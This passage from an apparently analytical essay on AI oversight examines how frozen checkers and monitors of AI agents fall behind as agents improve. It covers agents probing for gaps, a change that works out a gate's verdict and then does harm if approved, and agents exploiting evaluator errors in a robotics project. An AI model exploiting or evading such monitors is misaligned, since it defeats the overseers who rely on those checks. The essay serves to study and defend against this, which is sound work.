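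Updates can go wrong even without an agent pushing against the limits. *CITADEL* (2025) used a different collection of Android apps to test what appears to be the updating method that did best in Kamol and colleagues' experiment. After 2017 the detector flagged more and more harmless apps as malicious, and it missed almost no malware only because it flagged so many apps.

The source of the labels matters a lot. *ADAPT* (2025) avoids paying experts by training a detector on its own judgements, which improved results on Android malware. But this is risky for a checker that faces an opponent, because if the detector accepts a new kind of malware as harmless, it will train on that malware as an example of a harmless app in the next round.

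A checker's decisions can also distort the data used to update it. T-MACS is a program that helps emergency departments assess possible heart attacks. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* points out that using T-MACS changes the relation between symptoms and outcomes, so its success can make it less accurate. For example, if doctors treat the patients it flags and most recover, a new version might learn that their symptoms are not dangerous.

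It is even harder to find out whether a monitor of AI agents made the right decision. A children's hospital soon knows whether it has admitted a patient. But if a monitor blocks an agent's action, nobody finds out what the action would have done, and if the monitor lets subtle sabotage through, perhaps nobody will notice. If people review only the cases the monitor flags, they will correct its false alarms but not its missed harms, so each new version would be more permissive than the last.

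Anthropic partly avoids this by training its classifiers on artificial conversations generated from written rules, so users cannot teach the classifiers anything directly. However, artificial conversations may differ from real ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data more like real traffic could improve the classifiers, but using it would also give users some influence over them.

Versioned updates are a reasonable compromise, because people can inspect the new data and compare the new version with the old one before it takes over. But a patient opponent can still try to influence the data that people collect, and the checker still becomes outdated between updates. How long it can safely go without an update depends on the field. Monthly updates were frequent enough for the hospital in Perth, and the 2014 malware detectors lasted about nine months before their scores dropped sharply.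 The release of a new model is an obvious time to retest a monitor of AI agents, even if no test is scheduled.

Developers can also look for signs that a checker is out of date without labelling new data. Kamol and colleagues trained three detectors on the apps from 2013. One examined an app's files, one observed its behaviour and one analysed the structure of its code. On apps from 2014, the three mostly agreed. By 2024, they agreed less often than they would have by chance. A company that ran several different frozen checkers could treat growing disagreement as a warning that at least one of them needed replacing, although this would not reveal a blind spot they all shared.

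## Whether limited systems are outpaced

Companies have to keep replacing frozen checkers partly because the systems they check keep improving. Critics of limited systems also predict that nobody will want one once agents can do the same work without supervision. This is a separate problem, because a company could still put a limited checker in front of its agents if every customer switched from tools to agents, and the checker could become too weak for the job even if every company used one.

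### Users want action, not advice

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that people who ask for advice would rather have the result, and that a tool leaves them to do the rest of the work. A driver who asks for directions would rather arrive without driving, and an investor who asks which share to buy would rather have the profit.

That person also limits how much a faster AI can help. If people account for a share h of the time a task takes, and the AI's part becomes s times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

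1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a trader takes as long to approve each trade as a program takes to choose it, so h is 0.5. A program ten times as fast would make trading only 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast one would only double the speed. A competitor who removes the trader avoids this limit but takes a risk, because people may not understand a fault in time to stop the losses. Gwern gives the trading firm Knight Capital as an example.

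People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs and picked among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Gwern expects laws and the fear of rare disasters to slow the switch to agents in some fields, but thinks the pressure to switch will always exist.

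This is a strong argument against having a person approve every action, but a much weaker one against automatic checkers. A program that takes a hundredth of a second to check an action hardly delays an agent that took a minute to choose it. Customers who stop supervising their agents may need a checker more, because no person is catching the agents' mistakes.

### Choosing what to compute, learn and try

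Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns more efficiently if it can choose its own computations, data and experiments. For example, suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and a program has to find that dose to within a milligram. Testing every dose in turn could take about 1,000 tests. A program that chooses each dose based on earlier results can halve the range every time, so it needs only ten tests.

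The Go program AlphaGo shows the same advantage on a larger scale. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it try positions that never occurred in the human games. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system trained only on records of their behaviour has no examples of what to do after such a mistake.

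Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only give advice. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

However, the argument uses a very broad idea of agency. It counts a translation program as more agentic if it can choose which words of a sentence to concentrate on, though this gives it no power over anything outside the sentence. Developers can also let a system explore during training and then freeze it. For example, AlphaGo could have learned its moves by playing and then displayed them as advice. The argument is therefore stronger for agency during development than for agency in use. It is also useful to people who build checkers, who can let a checker choose its own training examples or practise against attackers before they freeze it.

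### Which decisions people give up

Drexler agrees that competition will push people to give AI systems control of *tactical* decisions, where speed is critical. A person cannot steer a defensive missile or trade shares as fast as a program. But he sees little pressure to hand over *strategic* decisions, which have higher stakes and allow more time to think. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them.

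Humans can keep control of strategy and still respond quickly, because they can approve a plan in advance that lets an AI act fast in certain circumstances. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it still allows an immediate counterstrike. If something truly unexpected happened, a leader could choose by instinct from a list of good options. Drexler also expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, since giving it up would expose them to growing risks for little benefit.

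The boundary between tactics and strategy is less firm than this suggests. If an AI chooses a company's supplier every week, its choices may leave the company dependent on a single supplier after a year, even though nobody decided that it should be. A leader who picks from a list also depends on the system that wrote it. Armstrong raises this worry about tools that summarise their own plans.

Recent figures on adoption support part of Gwern's case. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. However, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures show that companies are adopting agents, but not that adopters are outcompeting the rest.

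AI laboratories have delegated more of their work to AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, relays Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that deciding which research problems mattered was still the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly reports that the company's system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities.

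This is roughly the division that Drexler predicted, although it may not last. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. If it is roughly right, AI is taking over larger decisions than how to write a piece of code.

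Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that laboratories should keep people involved for the sake of speed as well as safety. They think people and AI systems have different strengths and so will make faster progress together than AI would alone. This contradicts Gwern's claim that people slow the work down, but the paper reports no experiments. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to surpass people in more and more respects, so their argument from speed will probably weaken over time, leaving the argument from safety.

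### Agents that edit their own improvement procedure

Researchers have built systems that adapt much more freely than the learner at the water tank, which could not change its own learning rule. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which a *task agent* does the work and a *meta agent* edits the program's code, including its own code. Both agents call a language model whose parameters never change.

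The experiment starts with one simple program and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the software picks a program from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That program writes a modified copy of itself, and the software tests the copy and adds it to the archive. The researchers ran this for 100 rounds and repeated it five times, with two tasks. One was to predict whether conferences had accepted certain research papers. The other was to design the rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The median results on new test tasks were:

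| Program | Papers judged correctly | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0% | 0.060 |
| Best program when the meta agent could edit itself | 71% | 0.372 |
| Best program when the meta agent stayed fixed | 0% | 0.213 |
| Earlier self-improving system, customised by hand for each task | 59% | 0.348 |

The starting program scored 0% on papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The difference between the self-editing programs and the customised system was not statistically significant, but the programs did about as well without anybody adapting them to each task.

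To test whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders. The original meta agent typically produced no improvement, while the meta agents from the earlier runs raised accuracy from 0% to about 62%. These agents had learned general methods, such as recording which changes had raised the score and saving notes for later rounds.

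This is progress in learning how to improve, but it does not show that improvement accelerates, and Zhang and colleagues say so. When they let the programs keep editing themselves on the mathematics task for 200 rounds, those with a head start from earlier runs reached 64% and those without one reached 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The part that stays fixed

Zhang and colleagues did not let even these programs change the tasks, the language model, the number of rounds or the evaluator, partly to stop them from cheating on the evaluation. In the main experiments, the researchers also fixed the rule for choosing which programs to copy. The programs ran in a sealed environment with limits on time and memory and no general access to the internet.

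Other research follows the same pattern. In nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, a system is improved against a fixed, external evaluator and people audit the results. Very few describe a system that also rewrites its own standard of success without human review. The survey covers only a sample of published work, so companies may have gone further in private.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that the quality of the evaluator limits how far any self-improvement loop can go. An adaptive system therefore still needs its fixed evaluator to tell improvements from mistakes. But this dependence gives the evaluator influence only over what the system learns. It does not stop the system from learning to exploit the evaluator's errors or from using its skills elsewhere.

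Most products that learn in use are simpler than hyperagents. Some chatbots save notes about their users, and some coding agents keep files of instructions for later sessions, but their developers generally don't change the model's parameters between releases. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes systems that update their memory or skills under a fixed rule from those that can edit the rule. Systems with a fixed rule can still be a problem for a frozen checker, because notes and skills can accumulate indefinitely. A checker that passed its tests against an agent in January may face a noticeably different agent in June, even without a new model release.

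### How fast the gap grows

Recent estimates suggest that the length of task AI can complete, METR's *time horizon*, doubles about every four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, gives 4.2 months for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. If the doubling time is d, a system's horizon after t months will have grown by a factor of

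2^(t/d)

A checker frozen for a year would then face systems with eight times the horizon of those it was built for. If they could do two-hour tasks when its developers froze it, they could do 16-hour tasks a year later. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which METR put at about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025:

| Time since the checker was frozen | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
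|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can confirm that the most capable models are still on this trend.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. According to its September 2026 figures, the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, or seven points in six months. That is about two fifths of the gap between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026.

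Six months of progress therefore looks like a near-tripling on one scale and less than half a model generation on the other. Both scales show only how quickly a system pulls ahead of a checker that stays the same. They don't measure how often the checker misses harm, and how the growing gap affects that rate depends on the task.

Many checkers also start out less capable than the systems they check. Suppose a company builds a small, cheap checker that scores ten points below its best agent on Epoch's index. After six months, the gap would be about 17 points, with only seven due to freezing the checker. Replacing it with another small one would bring the gap back only to ten.

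### Where these rates mislead

The rates overstate the problem when checking is easy, as it is for a proof kernel or a limit on payments. Longer tasks produce more steps, but each step is no harder to check. If the specification covers what matters, such a checker may never need to become more intelligent.

The rates understate the problem when the checked system searches for gaps. Suppose each new variant of a forbidden action has an independent 0.1% chance of passing. An agent that tries 100 variants in a task has about a 10% chance of getting at least one through. If it works eight times as long and tries 800, its chance rises to 55%. A more capable agent would probably also choose better variants, so its chance could be higher.

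*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents proposed new skills for a robot over 123 rounds. The project's evaluators relied on imperfect models of the physical world, and the paper reports that the agents exploited errors in those models and that more capable agents did so faster. This observation comes from a single project, but systems in the overoptimisation experiments also came to exploit a fixed judge's errors.

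*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if changes to a system can depend on the decision of the gate that approves or rejects them, any gate that always reaches a verdict must sometimes approve a change that is not an improvement or reject one that is. For example, a change could work out the gate's verdict on it, then do harm if approved and good if rejected, so either verdict would be wrong. As with the theorem about containing a superintelligence, a gate can stay safe by rejecting too much. Hiding the gate's code from the system should also make such changes harder to write, although the system may still learn a lot from repeated verdicts.

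### Replacing the checker more often

Frequent versioned updates are the most direct way to keep the gap small. At Epoch's rate, replacing a checker every six months would keep the part of the gap caused by freezing below seven points, and monthly replacement would keep it to about one. These figures hold only if each new version is up to date when it enters service. If people take two months to build and review a version, a checker replaced every six months would be between about two and nine points behind.

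In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) regularly replaced the AI reviewer in a self-improvement loop. The reviewer grades the programs that coding agents write, and stays frozen for a set period. During that period, the loop produces rival reviewers and tests them on a fixed set of program changes that people had accepted or rejected. The best reviewer on that set then takes over. With replaceable reviewers, the best coding agent passed 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% in a loop that relied only on fixed tests.

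A new reviewer can also correct its predecessor's faults. In a version of the loop for scientific papers, reviewers were too lenient towards papers written by AI. The researchers collected AI-written papers that a since-replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later candidate reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with papers by people and by AI.

Each replacement has a cost, because scores from the old reviewer no longer count and the software has to grade earlier work again. Suppose the loop makes B evaluations in total, and each replacement comes after ρ times as many evaluations as the last. The number of repeated evaluations is then at most

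ρB / (ρ − 1)

With ρ = 2, a loop of 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 repeats. But this schedule saves work by making replacements rarer as the loop continues. A company whose agents improve at a steady rate would need to replace its checker at regular intervals and retest it more often.

The new version may also be worse than the old one. If each version's measured accuracy could be off by up to two percentage points, a new version that scores higher could still be up to four points less accurate than the one it replaces. Larger test sets reduce this risk but require more labelling. For systems that modify themselves, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* recommends testing on data kept out of training, isolating versions from one another, and being able to restore an earlier version. The same precautions make sense for a checker.

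### Giving the checker more time

A company can also let an old checker think for longer. Iacob and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra passed 68.8% of a set of programming tasks at low reasoning effort, 76.8% at medium and 83.0% at high. Extra computing therefore made up for a considerable difference in ability, at least in writing programs. If checking benefits as much, a checker could run at high effort while the agent runs at low effort.

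Checking each action takes time and costs money, and the delay becomes more noticeable as agents get faster. Suppose an agent takes four seconds to choose an action and a checker takes one second to examine it. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, each action still takes 1.4 seconds including the check, so the work is only about 3.6 times as fast. A company could save time by checking only actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a document, but it would then depend on a cheaper program to recognise them.

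More time does not always help a checker. If it has no information about a new method of attack, it may reach the same wrong answer after a minute as after a second.

### Narrowing what the system can do

Designers can instead leave the checker unchanged and reduce the number of actions it has to judge. The experiments with hyperagents did this by denying the programs access to the internet and to their own evaluator. These limits become outdated more slowly than a learned judge because they do not depend on recognising harmful intent. For example, a program without a network connection cannot send an email, however long its time horizon.

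Limiting a system makes it less useful. Zhang and colleagues say that keeping parts of their system fixed improves safety and stability but limits how far it can modify itself, and they suggest loosening some of those limits in future work. Companies are also tempted to loosen limits, since an agent that cannot send email is worth less to a customer who wants their email answered. Gwern's economic argument applies here, because a competitor can win customers by permitting more. Narrow limits are therefore easiest to maintain where customers lose little from them or where the law imposes them on everybody.

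### Pacing the checked system

Developers could also slow the development of the systems that need checking. If capability rose at half of Epoch's current rate, a checker frozen for a year would fall seven points behind instead of 14. But useful abilities would arrive later too, including those that could be used to make better checkers.

Short pauses alone make little difference to the gap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a two-week pause in part of its training, which equals about half a point on Epoch's index if progress is steady. A pause helps mainly if developers use it to test and improve their checkers. They could make this routine by releasing a new model only after its checker has passed tests against it, though this would delay the release whenever the checker fails.

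A developer that slows down alone also falls behind its rivals. If it progressed at half the usual rate for a year, a rival that started level with it would end up seven points ahead. An agreement between developers could avoid this if each could verify that the others were complying.

Pacing a single system is easier because no rival has to agree to it. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could change faster than people can audit them, and the researchers stop their own experiments after a fixed number of rounds. A company could likewise let an agent edit its own software ten times, then require a review before the next ten. If each edit takes an hour and the review takes a day, the agent would spend most of its time waiting, so the company would soon want a faster reviewer.
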